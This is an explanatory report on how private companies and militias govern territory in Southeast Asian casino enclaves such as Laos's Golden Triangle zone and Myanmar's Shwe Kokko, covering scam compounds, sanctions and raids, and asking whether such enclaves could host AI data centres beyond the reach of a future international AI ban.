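# Special economic zones and casino enclaves as privately governed territory, and whether they could shelter AI data centres from a ban

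## How a private company comes to govern territory

A special economic zone is an area of a country where the state applies different rules on tax, trade, land or administration. Most are ordinary fenced factory districts, container ports or science parks. In a few places, a state or a militia allied with it has let a private company run territory almost as a government would, deciding who may live there, who patrols the streets and who supplies the power. The best-known examples are the Golden Triangle Special Economic Zone in Laos and Shwe Kokko in Myanmar, casino towns now notorious for online fraud. Foreign governments have tried for years to shut down the fraud, with mixed results. Their record is relevant to whether somebody could keep developing advanced AI in such a place if states agreed to ban it.

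### Zones, concessions and leases

Free ports, where traders could unload and re-export cargo with little interference from customs, are centuries old. The modern fenced zone dates from the 1960s, and zones multiplied from the 1980s as poorer countries tried to attract export factories. *The Sustainability Practices of Special Economic Zones* (2024), a note from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, repeats its 2019 estimate of more than 5,400 zones in 145 economies, including over 2,000 in China, with at least 500 more announced that year. The Jakarta Post's *'Las Vegas in Laos'* (2025) reports that governments in the countries along the Mekong have set up more than 90 in recent years. Zones appeal to governments that cannot repair their permit offices and power grids nationwide but can try to do so within one fenced area.

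A private company usually comes to govern territory through a concession, a contract by which a state grants a company land and certain powers over it for a fixed term. The company that holds the contract and runs the area is the concession holder, and the state on whose legal territory the area lies is the host state. The company normally leases the land, paying rent and handing the land back when the term ends. Ninety-nine-year leases are common, and the casino company in the Lao zone has one.

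Even a 99-year lease does not transfer sovereignty, which is the supreme legal authority over a territory. A tenant's rights come from the landlord's title, so the lease presupposes that the state still holds the title. A company also cannot be a sovereign in international law. Other governments still deal with the host state about anything that happens on the land, and its treaties normally apply there. The host state's legislature can still change the law inside the zone or cancel the contract, although the state may then owe the investor damages.

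Legal title and practical power can still be very far apart. The plainest wording is in the 1903 lease of Guantánamo Bay, an agreement between two states in which the United States recognised Cuba's "ultimate sovereignty" over the land but took "complete jurisdiction and control" for itself. The base remains, although Cuba has wanted it gone for more than sixty years. An enclave here means the private version of that arrangement, an area that a company or its armed partner runs inside a state that remains its legal sovereign.

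### The five powers

To say that a company "runs" a territory is vague, because the company may control a great deal in one respect and nothing in another. We can compare cases more exactly by looking at five powers. States often hand over each of them, as the right-hand column shows.

| Power | What its holder decides | An ordinary case of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Who may build, rent and sublet | A developer leases a site from the state and sublets plots to factories |
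| Entry | Who may come in, live and work there | An airport company checks passes at the gates to its restricted areas |
| Armed force | Who guards the place and can detain people | A prison company's guards hold people whom a court has sentenced |
| Utilities | Who supplies electricity, water and communications | Two companies took over Manila's water supply in 1997 on 25-year concessions |
| Law and revenue | Who writes the rules, settles disputes and collects the money | A toll-road company sets conditions of use and keeps the tolls |

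The Manila water companies were not a government. They held one of the five powers, a regulator oversaw them, and they had no say over who could live in the city. Ordinary zones often do a little more. In a 2024 UNCTAD survey of 42 zones, 76 per cent said they provided clean energy infrastructure to their tenants and 71 per cent said they offered waste management. These are still services a landlord might provide, and the police in these zones answer to the state.

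The trouble starts when one holder has most of the five powers over the same territory. A company that controls the gate, the guards and the generators can keep an inspector out without disputing the state's right to send one. Armed force probably matters most, since whoever holds it can usually take or keep the other powers. Utilities deserve nearly as much attention because an enclave can hire its own guards but often has to buy electricity from an outside supplier, which can cut it off.

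### Sovereignty by degrees

In *Neoliberalism as Exception*, the anthropologist Aihwa Ong (2006) argued that East and Southeast Asian governments deliberately make exceptions to their usual ways of governing in order to compete in the world economy. China's market zones inside a socialist economy are a leading example. On this view, the government itself draws a zone's boundary and relaxes its own rules inside, expecting investment in return. Much later work on Asian zones starts from Ong's account.

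Ong's companion concept is "graduated sovereignty", the idea that a state can govern different people and places with different intensity at the same time. Ong's *Globalization and New Strategies of Ruling in Developing Countries* sets out the concept and is mainly about people. Its Malaysian examples, all nominally citizens of the same country, include well-connected Malay businessmen who receive tax breaks and state bailouts, young women who work under tight discipline in free trade zones run by semi-official corporate agencies, and forest peoples whom the state barely protects.

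The idea also applies to territory. Ong's example is Sijori, a cross-border production area that combined Indonesian labour, Malaysian technicians and Singaporean managers. Quasi-governmental agencies ran such areas, and in Ong's words they "take over the local functions of the state without challenging its formal sovereignty". This nearly describes a concession holder, except that Ong's agencies were partly public.

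A state can also reassert control after loosening it. Ong recounts that during the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, Thailand and Indonesia accepted the International Monetary Fund's terms, while Malaysia reimposed controls on money crossing its borders. Malaysia could do so because it still had a working central bank and a border. A host state that has let someone else's guards control entry to a zone is in a weaker position.

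Neveling's *The anthropology of special economic zones* disputes this framing. It traces the language of exception to the jurist Carl Schmitt, who defined the sovereign as whoever controls the state of exception, and complains that this language turned the zones into places "without capitalists". The criticism is fair for the enclaves in Laos and Myanmar, which have identifiable founders with money at stake. A theory based only on the state's calculations will miss theirs. *Contested Borderlands* (2024), which draws on fieldwork in the Lao zone between 2014 and 2018, takes a position between the two. It presents the zone as part of the Lao state's own effort to build up its borderlands, but finds the actual division of authority fragmented and opaque.

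A second difficulty is that some enclaves were never exceptions made by a government. *Compound Crime* (Amerhauser and Thill, 2025), a report for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, notes that fraud operations occupy both genuine special economic zones and self-proclaimed ones. Shwe Kokko lies in territory that Myanmar's central government does not effectively control. Ong's essay calls places where rights hardly reach and outlaw groups live "brown" areas, a term that fits Shwe Kokko better than "zone" does. Ong's theory therefore explains Laos reasonably well, but Myanmar only in part.

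### From casinos to online fraud

Gambling is illegal in mainland China, so casinos just across the border were a good business. Amerhauser and Thill trace the fraud industry's roots to Chinese-speaking criminal networks, some of which moved to Southeast Asia after China cracked down on domestic casinos in the 2000s. Many operators then added online gambling, but Chinese enforcement against it tightened through the 2010s, and in 2019 Cambodia stopped issuing online gambling licences. Then the pandemic closed the borders and emptied the casinos.

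The operators were left with hotels, staff dormitories, internet connections and employees who already knew how to handle customers online, and they used all of it for fraud. Amerhauser and Thill write that criminal groups reassigned workers from online gambling and forcibly recruited tens of thousands more. In one common method, workers message huge numbers of strangers, befriend or romance the few who answer, and persuade them to put money into a fake investment until their savings are gone. The casinos still helped launder the proceeds, because a criminal can deposit stolen money in a gambling account, bet a little of it and withdraw the rest as winnings.

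A scam compound is a guarded site where this work happens. Many have high walls, barbed wire and cameras that point inward, as well as dormitories, shops and clinics, so workers have no reason to leave and often cannot. Amerhauser and Thill found that compounds cluster where state control is weak or criminals have co-opted it, often in remote border areas. Even the remote compounds have electricity and internet access.

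The newest estimate of the scam industry's size comes from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), which put 2025 losses at between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion across East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand, as reported in Koroleva's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* (2026). The South China Morning Post's *Asia-Pacific cyberscam victims lost up to US$114 billion last year* (2026) reports an increase of at least threefold since 2023. The growth looks large, even though some of it may come from counting more countries, since UNODC's (2024) estimate of $18 billion to $37 billion for 2023 covered only East and Southeast Asia.

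Estimates of the enclaves' income are less reliable than estimates of victims' losses. Global Issues' *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia's multi-billion-dollar scam centres* (2026), which covers a study by the UN's human rights office, reports at least 300,000 workers across Southeast Asia. It places 74 per cent of compounds in the Mekong region and puts revenue there at perhaps $43.8 billion a year. The United States Institute of Peace published the same revenue figure in 2024, so it is probably out of date.

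### Why zones suit criminals

In *Cybercrimes, Human Trafficking, and Cryptocurrency in Southeast Asia's Special Economic Zones*, a May 2026 report for the New Lines Institute, a US think tank, Mark Bruno argues that none of this is an accident of location, because the light oversight, private administration and preferential legal treatment that draw investors to a zone also shelter organised crime. A factory owner likes dealing with one landlord instead of five ministries, and a fraud gang likes having only one party to pay. Bruno describes militias on the Myanmar border that sell Chinese syndicates land, power, security and insulation from enforcement, which covers most of the five powers.

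Bruno's most telling case is the digital trade zone that East Timor created in its Oecusse exclave in December 2024. By late August 2025, police had raided a suspected scam centre there, detained more than 30 foreigners who were working without permission, and seized SIM cards and Starlink satellite internet equipment.

The argument is still overstated if it means that zones themselves breed crime. Bruno examines places where things went badly wrong, and thousands of zones elsewhere have no scam compounds. The compounds don't need zones either, since Amerhauser and Thill found them in capital cities, ordinary towns and sometimes a single apartment. Some of Bruno's numbers also need care, as the report puts the industry's income at over 40 per cent of Cambodia's economy in one passage and at up to 60 per cent in another.

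In all the bad cases, a militia, a tycoon or a compromised official provides protection. At Clark Freeport in the Philippines, by contrast, no private army controlled access. Several agencies divided the supervision of offshore gambling firms there, and criminals exploited the gaps between them, but a raid in May 2023 freed more than 1,100 people. Zone status makes it easier to set up out of sight, but an operator who wants to stay after the authorities have noticed needs somebody who can keep them out.

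### The AI question

Advanced AI needs much more hardware than fraud, which requires little beyond people, phones and a connection. Developers build and run AI systems on accelerators, specialised chips such as data-centre GPUs, which they install by the thousand in buildings with heavy power and cooling. Training builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers over an enormous quantity of data. Inference runs a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. It can need far fewer chips, so an enclave too small for training might still be able to run inference.

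The region's criminal economy already has some experience with large-scale computing. Bruno notes that when the US Treasury sanctioned Cambodia's Prince Group in October 2025, it also flagged a bitcoin-mining company in Laos that had allegedly sent large amounts of bitcoin to wallets controlled by the group's chairman. Mining machines cannot train AI models, but like AI hardware, they are specialised, housed in racks and use a lot of electricity.

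An AI prohibition would be an international agreement that forbids developing AI above a set level of computing or capability. No such prohibition is in force as of December 2026, although several groups have drafted treaty texts. If one came into force, it would bind states, and a host state that joined would be responsible for compliance across all its territory, including leased land. The state might not be able to enforce the prohibition on that land, because it would have to either get inspectors into a site that someone else guards or cut off the chips, power and data links the site depends on.

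## The Golden Triangle Special Economic Zone in Laos

The Golden Triangle is the area where Laos, Thailand and Myanmar meet on the Mekong River, and in the 1970s it was the world's largest source of illegal opium. The special economic zone is on the Lao bank, in the Tonpheung district of Bokeo province, and the Kings Romans casino is at its centre. The zone's founder and chairman is Zhao Wei, a veteran of Macao's casino industry who ran casinos in the Myanmar border town of Mong La before he came to Laos. His company, the Kings Romans Group, is registered in Hong Kong and is called Dok Ngiew Kham in Laos.

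### The 2007 bargain

The Lao government wanted to develop Tonpheung long before Zhao arrived, partly to end the district's reputation as a drug zone. A state enterprise and a Thai company were responsible for the work for more than ten years but made no progress, according to the National Committee for Special and Specific Economic Zone's *Development Strategy for Special and Specific Economic Zone* (2012), the official plan for the country's zones. In 2006 the province began looking for investors with their own money. On 26 April 2007 the government signed a contract with a Chinese-owned company from Myanmar, which then registered in Laos as Dok Ngiew Kham. The contract covered 827 hectares and a tourism project worth $87 million.

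Both numbers soon grew. A decree of February 2010 turned the project into a special economic zone, and by mid-2011 the developer had spent $602 million, nearly seven times what it had promised. The zone now covers about 10,000 hectares, roughly the area of Paris. Forested hills and a nature reserve take up 7,000 of them, and the other 3,000 are for development. *Transnational Crime and Geopolitical Contestation along the Mekong* (2023), a report by the conflict-research organisation Crisis Group, put the built-up area at about 1,000 hectares in March 2023, when the group's staff visited.

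Sources disagree about the length of the lease. Most, including the state-run Vientiane Times in December 2024, give 99 years. But a 2018 factsheet from IOM, the UN's migration agency, gives 50 years, and The Nation's *Bokeo International Airport opens as new gateway to the Golden Triangle* (2026) gives 55. A 99-year lease would run until 2106.

*Contested Borderlands* puts the leasing fee at $850,000, which is less than a dollar per hectare per year if it was a single payment for the whole area and term. The company also owed the state annual payments, but the government let it keep 70 per cent of them to cover the cost of building a 46-kilometre concrete road and protecting an eroding riverbank. Laos therefore received much of the price as public works, which suits a government short of cash but makes it hard to check how much the land earned.

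The state also owns part of the venture. Early reports put its share at 20 per cent. Some of Crisis Group's sources thought the share rose in 2010, when the government upgraded the project and added land. Others thought it rose by 10 percentage points when Zhao got permission for an airport. As both regulator and shareholder, Laos loses money when it closes a profitable business in the zone.

The bargain did bring development to Bokeo, which used to be one of the poorest provinces in Laos. Crisis Group's *Stepping into South East Asia's Most Conspicuous Criminal Enclave* (2024), which is otherwise highly critical of the zone, reports that Bokeo has reduced poverty faster than any other province since 2013. Any Lao official who wanted to close the zone would have to explain what would replace it.

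### Decree 443/PM

The contract for the Golden Triangle zone predates most of the law that governs it. Decree 443/PM, which the prime minister issued in October 2010, set general rules for all Lao zones under the slogan "smaller administration unit but wider society". In practice, this meant having few officials, handling permits through one office and leaving much to the developer. Each zone was to have a management committee and an economic executive board, and a national committee supervised all the zones.

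*Contested Borderlands* explains that under the decree, the company in the Golden Triangle zone deals with trouble first, and the state's police step in when the company cannot settle it. The company therefore decides, in most cases, whether the police hear of a problem. In an ordinary industrial park, by contrast, the police are responsible for public order and private guards help them.

Two years later, the government reviewed the arrangement and found it working badly, but mostly blamed its own side. The National Committee for Special and Specific Economic Zone complained that officials posted to the zone did not understand the policy and could not get visas quickly enough for the developer's important visitors. The committee worried that such delays would discourage further investment. It also mentioned the casino's "social problems" and the area's continuing reputation for drugs.

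A new general decree replaced 443/PM in June 2018. According to JCLao's *New Decree Offers Tax Breaks For Investors in Lao SEZs*, the old decree had not matched reality, and some zones had issued their own rules that conflicted with it. The new decree confirms that buildings and land rights return to the state when a concession ends, which is a weak safeguard if the concession has eighty years left.

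### Land, entry and transport

Kings Romans holds most of the power over land. It can sublease plots or transfer the rights to them, set prices, vet applicants and choose its tenants. By 2016 it had brought in 59 enterprises, and the 2025 tax register lists 1,849 business units. The Lao state still licenses companies and approves major construction, so it can veto large projects.

The company needed the state to clear the land. The original plans called for moving several villages, and one of them, Ban Khouane, moved to new houses elsewhere in the zone in 2011 and 2012. The walls cracked and the roofs leaked after the first rainy season, and the villagers received too little compensation. Zhao promoted the new village as a tourist attraction.

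Lao immigration officers and the Kings Romans casino share control over entry. The officers stamp passports at the river crossing, but *Contested Borderlands* reports that, at the time of its fieldwork, travellers were treated according to how much money they were likely to bring. Ordinary casino customers from China received a ten-day pass and left their passports with a Kings Romans office on the Thai bank. The biggest gamblers skipped the border checks and rode to the casino in luxury cars.

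Company staff did much of the workers' paperwork. In 2018 group leaders in casino uniforms carried stacks of passports from counter to counter, with a 100-yuan note in each to speed up processing. Lao and Chinese employees sat side by side at the front desks, although work visas still came from Vientiane, the capital. Burmese workers, the largest group of cheap labour, had to do their own paperwork. One said that the price of a residence document had risen from $19 a year to $76 for six months, an eightfold increase in the annual cost.

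These distinctions also apply to vehicles, through their number plates. Under Decree 443/PM, vehicles with green plates may drive only inside the zone, yellow plates allow limited travel outside it, and blue plates, usually for government or privileged vehicles, allow much wider travel. The Lao police issue the plates. One officer asked a Chinese worker for $137.50 to register a motorbike and eventually settled for $88, but the receipt showed $82.50.

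Zhao has also spent heavily on transport. Most Chinese visitors used to fly to Chiang Rai in Thailand and drive 61 kilometres to the casino, which gave Thailand some control over who got there. The airport was first planned inside the zone, but Thai and Myanmar airspace was too close, so the builders used an old airstrip five kilometres away. It officially opened on 6 March 2026, and a Kings Romans affiliate holds it under a separate 50-year concession. For now it has one daily flight, to Vientiane. The Nation reports plans for routes to Kunming, Guangzhou and Hong Kong, which would let Chinese visitors bypass Thailand.

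The river port is a similar project for cargo. In 2020 a Kings Romans subsidiary reportedly paid the government $50 million for a majority stake in a port at Ban Mom, a few kilometres upstream, on a site of more than 2,000 hectares. *Golden Triangle SEZ international border facility on track for completion in 2024* (The Star, 2023) reported that work on an international border post and port for the zone began in May 2023. Lao officers can inspect what arrives at both the airport and the port, which remain legal entry points to Laos. But in the zone's old immigration hall, Lao officers already worked beside company staff, and they may find it awkward to search the cargo of the company that owns the building.

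### Electricity and telecoms

The developer built the zone's electricity, water and telecoms systems, according to the official strategy of 2012. Crisis Group also saw water treatment and sanitation plants in 2023. The government's investor profile, Invest Laos' *Golden Triangle Special Economic Zone*, lists telecommunications and internet services among the businesses open to investors, so private operators could run these networks too.

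It is unclear who sells the zone its electricity today, or which operators connect it to the wider internet. The Lao national grid is the most likely electricity supplier, but the power could also come from Thailand, just across the river. The Lao government could cut off power from the national grid without sending police into the zone, and the Thai government could do the same if the power comes from Thailand.

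### Law and revenue

Laos bans gambling but makes an exception for the zone. The company sets general employment conditions, and pay at the casino varied by nationality. A worker told the researcher that Chinese card dealers earned $479.50 a month, while Lao citizens could work only as croupiers and earned $260, the casino's lowest rate.

The company also pays the Lao officials who are supposed to supervise it. *Contested Borderlands* reports that Kings Romans funds the salaries, bonuses and pension allowances of government officials and staff in the zone, and adjusts them according to the zone's economic performance. This gives officials a personal reason not to look too closely at a tenant that brings in a lot of business.

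Some disputes never reach a court. When a Ukrainian casino worker crashed a motorbike while drunk and left a Chinese passenger in a coma, the company confiscated her passport and salary card. The Lao police then enforced a deal the company had arranged, holding her passport as a guarantee until she reached a private settlement with the passenger's family.

Crisis Group found in March 2023 that nearly everything in the zone had to be paid for in yuan, and that the clocks were set to Beijing time. That June the minister of public security, Vilay Lakhamfong, visited and ordered businesses to use the Lao currency, the kip, according to The Star's *Lao PM instructs Bokeo SEZ to use kip in financial dealings* (2023). The order seems to have had limited effect, because three years later the prime minister was still asking for all trade, wages and investment in the zone to go through Lao banks.

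Laos does collect tax in the zone, but only 32.27 billion kip (about $1.5 million) in 2025. Vientiane Times' *Golden Triangle revenue slumped in 2025 amid business closures* and The Laotian Times' *Golden Triangle SEZ Tax Revenue Plunges 49% in 2025* both report a fall of 49 per cent, but the kip amounts in both articles imply a fall of 75 to 80 per cent. About three-quarters of the zone's businesses file tax returns, compared with 55 per cent across Bokeo. The zone's tax office wants all the fees for the identity and residence cards of Kings Romans' foreign staff to reach the state budget, which suggests that some have not.

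### Who polices the zone

The two main field accounts disagree about armed force. *Contested Borderlands* describes shared policing, in which company guards keep order and handle minor disputes, Lao police take the cases the guards cannot resolve, and Lao soldiers and police also patrol the zone.

After a two-day visit in March 2023, Crisis Group reported that the zone's authorities had sole jurisdiction in practice. Their private police force called itself a public security bureau, like the police in China, and Lao police reportedly needed permission to enter the zone. Crisis Group added in a later photo essay that Lao immigration officers stamp arriving visitors' passports, but that "signs of their authority stop there".

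Some of the difference comes from timing. Online fraud boomed between the end of the fieldwork in 2018 and the visit in 2023, which gave the company's tenants much more to hide. By February 2022, provincial labour officials were trying to protect women whom employers in the zone had held against their will. Lao authorities had little power to operate there, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Lao officials propose new labor contract to protect workers in Chinese-run SEZ* (2022).

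Zhao already controlled access in 2014. *Contested Borderlands* reports that its researcher had clearance from the zone's Lao vice chairman that year but still needed Zhao's explicit permission to interview workers or enter company offices. The Lao police still had a presence when Crisis Group visited. Its staff saw hotels displaying police posters that banned torture and human trafficking and told people to hand over illegal weapons and electric shock devices during December 2022.

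Method and sources probably explain more. The researcher first arrived with a documentary crew that was to set up a film school at Zhao's request. When the school closed after a month, the researcher stayed on, taught English and Chinese, translated at a clinic and often ate with Lao officials and casino managers. Visits over four years show how a place works far better than a two-day trip does. But Lao officials have a strong incentive to tell a guest that the state is in charge, and part of the study's description of police powers comes from Decree 443/PM, which sets out what should happen.

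Crisis Group's evidence has the opposite bias. Its footnotes on policing cite Chinese and Myanmar residents of the zone, law enforcement officials in Thailand and a news report, but no Lao officials. Foreign police who cannot get suspects out of the zone are likely to call it lawless. Crisis Group is also right to write "reportedly", because nobody in the report describes seeing a Lao policeman turned away at the gate.

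The Lao police raids that *Contested Borderlands* describes took place in the "Burmese village", a settlement of shacks on the edge of the zone where about 40,000 people lived. One informant said that officers had detained about 250 people that day and that the price of release had risen from $30 to $90. Many Burmese workers preferred the company's dormitories, partly because they were free and partly because Lao authorities checked them less. Lao police could therefore be very active among the poor at the zone's edge and still keep out of the company's buildings.

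An outsider who wants something in the zone inspected needs access to the building that holds it. Crisis Group saw four high-rises in the centre of the zone with barred windows, razor wire and a single entrance under 24-hour guard. Guards searched vehicles as they left. Local people said the workers inside were prisoners forced to run online scams. Other scam offices nearby had no visible security, reportedly because their staff worked there willingly and for pay.

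Lao police sometimes acted against the company's business, and in the best-documented cases they worked with Chinese police. In September 2011, a joint operation found a large haul of methamphetamine on the casino's grounds. In 2015, Chinese authorities, working with local Lao officials, closed an online casino in the zone after it cheated Chinese citizens.

China has protected Zhao as well. In April 2011 the gang of Naw Kham, a warlord who robbed boats on the Mekong, seized a casino boat with nineteen people aboard, and Zhao reportedly paid $750,000 to get them back. That October, thirteen Chinese sailors were murdered on the river. China blamed Naw Kham, captured him in Laos with Lao help, executed him and began regular patrols with armed boats. Investigators also concluded that Thai soldiers had probably done the shooting. Naw Kham's execution removed Zhao's main rival on the river, and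 the Chinese patrols made the zone much safer.

### A broker state or a tool of control

The Thai scholar Pinkaew Laungaramsri calls Laos a "broker state", one that gives foreign investors power over its territory in return for money. Laungaramsri also writes of "commodified sovereignty", meaning that the government treats its right to rule as something it can sell, and regards the zone as a new form of Chinese imperialism. The main evidence for this view is that villagers lost their land and that the government stayed silent when the United States accused Zhao of serious crimes.

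Andrew Walker, Antonella Diana and Danielle Tan see a larger role for the state in the same borderlands. Walker found that globalisation had brought more regulation to the Lao-Thai border. He argued that scholars exaggerate how exceptional special zones are, because governments everywhere want to manage people and territory. Diana describes Lao policy as "ad-hoc experimentation", in which the government grants an investor unusual freedom and can take it back, as it did at the casino town of Boten. Tan argues that zones give Vientiane more control over remote areas while others pay for the roads.

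*Contested Borderlands* sides with this second group, citing the immigration desks, work permits and police raids as signs that the state was present and getting stronger. The evidence is good, but it comes mainly from the state's dealings with migrant workers. A government can be strict with Burmese labourers and still obey a Chinese casino owner, so the harder test is what Laos does when its interests conflict with Zhao's.

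The disagreement is partly about motive and partly about ability. A government that has acted as a broker and sold its authority might no longer be able to use it, whereas one that has only lent it can take it back, and should do so when the investor becomes a liability. Events since 2018 give some idea of which description is more accurate.

### Sanctions, medals and raids

On 30 January 2018 the US Treasury named Zhao's network a transnational criminal organisation. It accused the network of using the casino for drug trafficking, money laundering, bribery, and trafficking in people and wildlife. Zhao called the allegations groundless. Three days before the designation, a Lao deputy prime minister, Somdy Duangdy, had given him a development prize at the zone's annual festival, in front of national television cameras.

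The sanctions did little visible damage. They can freeze assets within American reach and stop Americans from doing business with a target, but the zone ran on yuan and its customers were Chinese. Five years later, visiting Crisis Group staff watched people make several separate million-dollar cash transactions at the casino cashier, with the banknotes in shopping bags. The airport and port projects went ahead in the meantime, and in October 2022 the Lao government gave Zhao a medal for courage.

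Laungaramsri's theory explains this period well. *Contested Borderlands* instead interprets the government's silence as a strategy to protect a development project. That may be true, but a broker would also protect an investor for the sake of the investment, so the silence alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

China had much more influence than the United States. Even before 2023, the zone's management had closed several scam operations, particularly those that used enslaved workers, after pressure from the Lao government and Beijing. Many operators moved to Myanmar. A larger crackdown began on 9 August 2024, when Lao authorities ordered all illegal businesses to leave the zone by 25 August. Lao and Chinese police started raids several days before the deadline and reportedly detained more than 2,000 people, according to International IDEA's *Laos* (2024). They deported most of the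 detainees, mainly to China.

The raids show that Laos could still act in the zone. Whatever permission its police needed to enter in 2023, they entered in force a year later, and there are no reports that the company's guards resisted. This is strong evidence for Walker, Diana and Tan's view, at least about Laos's ability to act. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Golden Kings Romans Group has not responded to* records that raids continued after the deadline and that Laos's highest court planned a special court inside the zone for its scam and trafficking cases.

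However, the choice of targets supports Laungaramsri, because the order was aimed at illegal businesses in the zone and left the concession alone. It also gave sixteen days' notice, enough time for any well-organised gang to pack its computers and leave. On 6 December 2024, less than four months after the order, a provincial governor presented Zhao with another medal. The Laotian Times' *Golden Triangle Magnate Awarded Medal for Contributions to Laos Security* (2024) reports that the medal recognised a gift of 1.3 billion kip, about $59,400, to a provincial police command. Zhao was now helping to fund police outside the zone as well as the officials inside it.

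Both theories also understate China's role. Laos ignored American accusations for years, while its largest known operations against crime on Zhao's premises all had Chinese partners. Beijing had reasons to be selective about enforcement. Chinese state media praised Zhao as a self-made success, and the zone gave China a friendly foothold on the Mekong, but Chinese citizens were among the fraud victims and captive workers. The Lao state kept its authority over the zone and used it most forcefully when China wanted it to.

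### The zone in late 2026

Since the raids, the government and the company have presented themselves as partners in a clean-up. In September 2025 the public security ministry and the zone's executives jointly hosted foreign ambassadors at the zone, where company representatives promised a modern city built on safety and investment, according to The Star's *Golden Triangle SEZ in Laos vows safer future, new economy* (2025). A month later, The Nation's *Spotlight on Zhao Wei after KK Park scam crackdown* cited an unconfirmed report that suspected Chinese gang leaders were heading for Kings Romans after fleeing an army attack on a scam compound in Myanmar.

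The clean-up has damaged the zone's economy. By the end of 2025, 551 of the 1,849 businesses on the tax register had stopped operating. In 2023 residents told Crisis Group that 70,000 Chinese people lived and worked in the zone, although many had left during the pandemic and were only gradually returning. The prime minister's office now counts a little over 10,000 registered workers and a similar number of investors, residents and tourists. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is hearsay and the second leaves out anyone without papers, but such a large fall is hard to explain by counting methods alone. It suggests that much of the zone's legal business depended on illegal business, whose workers also rented rooms and bought food there.

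Vientiane Times' *PM calls for stronger regulation of Golden Triangle SEZ* reports that the prime minister, Sonexay Siphandone, visited in August 2026 and asked for closer regulation of who enters and leaves, the use of Lao banks for all transactions, a more effective management committee and a concession agreement brought into line with Lao law. The zone had attracted about $10 billion since 2007, but its developers had completed only 60 per cent of the activities in their contracts. More than 400 government officials now work there.

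Sonexay's requests cover entry, money and law, three areas in which the company had taken over much of the state's work. He was still making them nineteen years into the concession, which suggests that Laos had not used the zone as an instrument of control all along. Laos may instead have sold Zhao the use of its authority, kept the ability to take it back, and started to do so after the fraud had become an embarrassment to China. It has not tried to remove Zhao. A breach of contract might give it grounds, but removing him would also reduce the government's own share and its officials' pay.

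Arrests have continued elsewhere in Laos. Police caught more than 6,500 suspected scammers nationwide in 2026, according to *Laos Cybercrime Crackdown Nets Over 6500 Scammers* (Kim, 2026). *Laos Deports 118 Chinese Nationals in Call Center Crackdown* (Tomas, 2026) reported that police in Bokeo deported the group on 2 October. By early November, the zone itself was showing "clear signs of life and economic revival", according to *Laos Cracksdown on Golden Triangle Scam Hubs* (Srisuk, 2026).

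Zhao's own position is less certain. Then 74, he missed the opening of his airport in March 2026, reportedly because he was in Vientiane for medical treatment. The guests included Somsavat Lengsavad, a former deputy prime minister who chaired the national committee for the zones in 2011 and whom The Nation describes as a close associate of Zhao. The concession belongs to a company and will outlast its founder, but much of his protection came from personal ties like this one, and a successor would have to rebuild them.

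## Shwe Kokko in Myanmar

Shwe Kokko is on the Myanmar bank of the Moei River, opposite Thailand. A militia already held the land when She Zhijiang, a Chinese-born gambling businessman, arrived with money to build on it, whereas Zhao Wei got his land through a contract with the Lao government. Myanmar's government formally approved only a small housing estate in Shwe Kokko, and the rest of the town depends on the militia's protection.

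### The militia and its land

Shwe Kokko is about 16 kilometres north of Myawaddy, a trading town in Karen State (officially Kayin State). Until 1995 the main Karen rebel organisation, the Karen National Union (KNU), held a fortified trading post nearby and taxed goods crossing the river. Karen Peace Support Network's *Gambling Away Our Lands* (2020), a briefing by Karen civil society groups that want the project cancelled, describes how the army captured the post in February 1995 with help from Karen fighters who had broken away from the KNU. One of their commanders, Saw Chit Thu, had served in the KNU battalion based there. The army let his men share in the border trade, and the village of Shwe Kokko grew up around their sawmill.

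In 2010 the army turned most of these fighters into the Karen Border Guard Force, which took the name Karen National Army (KNA) in 2024. The militia came under army command, but the army gave it great freedom to do business in return for its loyalty. Naw Betty Han, Kean and Lawi Weng report in *Will the Kayin BGF go quietly?* that by early 2021 the militia had casinos along the river, mines, and dozens of illegal trade gates in Myawaddy that handled up to $1 billion of goods a year. Saw Chit Thu could therefore offer an investor territory, guards and a way across the border without asking the government for them.

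### The agreement with She Zhijiang

She Zhijiang was born in a poor village in Hunan, China, in 1982, left school at 14 and learned to code. Saudi Gazette reports that he appears to have moved to the Philippines in his early twenties and gone into online gambling there. He became a Cambodian citizen in January 2017. According to Cheng (2022), in *Shwe Kokko Special Economic Zone / Yatai New City*, he needed a new location because China was pressing Cambodia and the Philippines to rein in online gambling, and the operators wanted somewhere easy to reach where Chinese authorities had little influence.

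In December 2016 the businessman signed an agreement with Saw Chit Thu to develop what they presented as a new special economic zone, according to *Shwe Kokko* (2026), a study by Myanmar Witness, a group that verifies footage from Myanmar. He would provide the money and Chinese infrastructure, and Saw Chit Thu's militia would provide security. They later named the project Yatai New City, after the businessman's company, Yatai International Holding Group.

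Other accounts date the deal later. Naw Betty Han's article *Shwe Kokko*, in the magazine Frontier Myanmar, dates the partnership agreement to February 2017, the month the local company, Myanmar Yatai, registered. That September, the partners held a signing ceremony at a business convention in Yangon and invited the city's mayor and a Chinese diplomat to witness it. They probably agreed on the deal privately before completing the paperwork and holding the ceremony.

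In December 2016 the developers took their plans to Nang Khin Htwe Myint, the chief minister of Karen State. Her government could not approve investments of more than $5 million, so it referred the developers to the Myanmar Investment Commission, a national body. They started work in 2017 without waiting for the commission's answer.

According to official records, the militia held 20 per cent of the project's first phase. Directors from Cambodia and Malaysia held the rest, about 68 per cent and 12 per cent respectively. The Cambodian share was probably She Zhijiang's, since the investment permit lists him as a Cambodian citizen under another name, Tang Kriang Krai. These shares apply only to the part that Myanmar approved. It is much less clear how the partners divide income from the rest of the city.

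### The approved villas and the advertised city

In July 2018 the investment commission approved 59 luxury villas on 10.3 hectares, at a cost of $22.5 million. Meanwhile, Yatai was advertising a $15 billion city, more than 650 times the cost of the approved project, which it expected to finish in 2027. The plans included an airport, casinos, a 1,200-room hotel, an industrial zone, a safari park and a firearms training centre.

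Sources disagree about the city's planned area. Naw Betty Han gives 180,000 acres, or about 730 square kilometres. The Karen Peace Support Network found the same number in the company's own booklet, but in *mu*, a Chinese unit of about a sixth of an acre. That would make the area roughly 120 square kilometres. The smaller area is almost certainly right, because the two sources also give the same number in different units for the first phase.

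Satellite images show that by early 2026 the town covered eight or nine square kilometres, about eighty times the area of the approved site but only roughly 7 per cent of the city the partners had advertised. Cheng estimated that construction had cost around $500 million by 2022.

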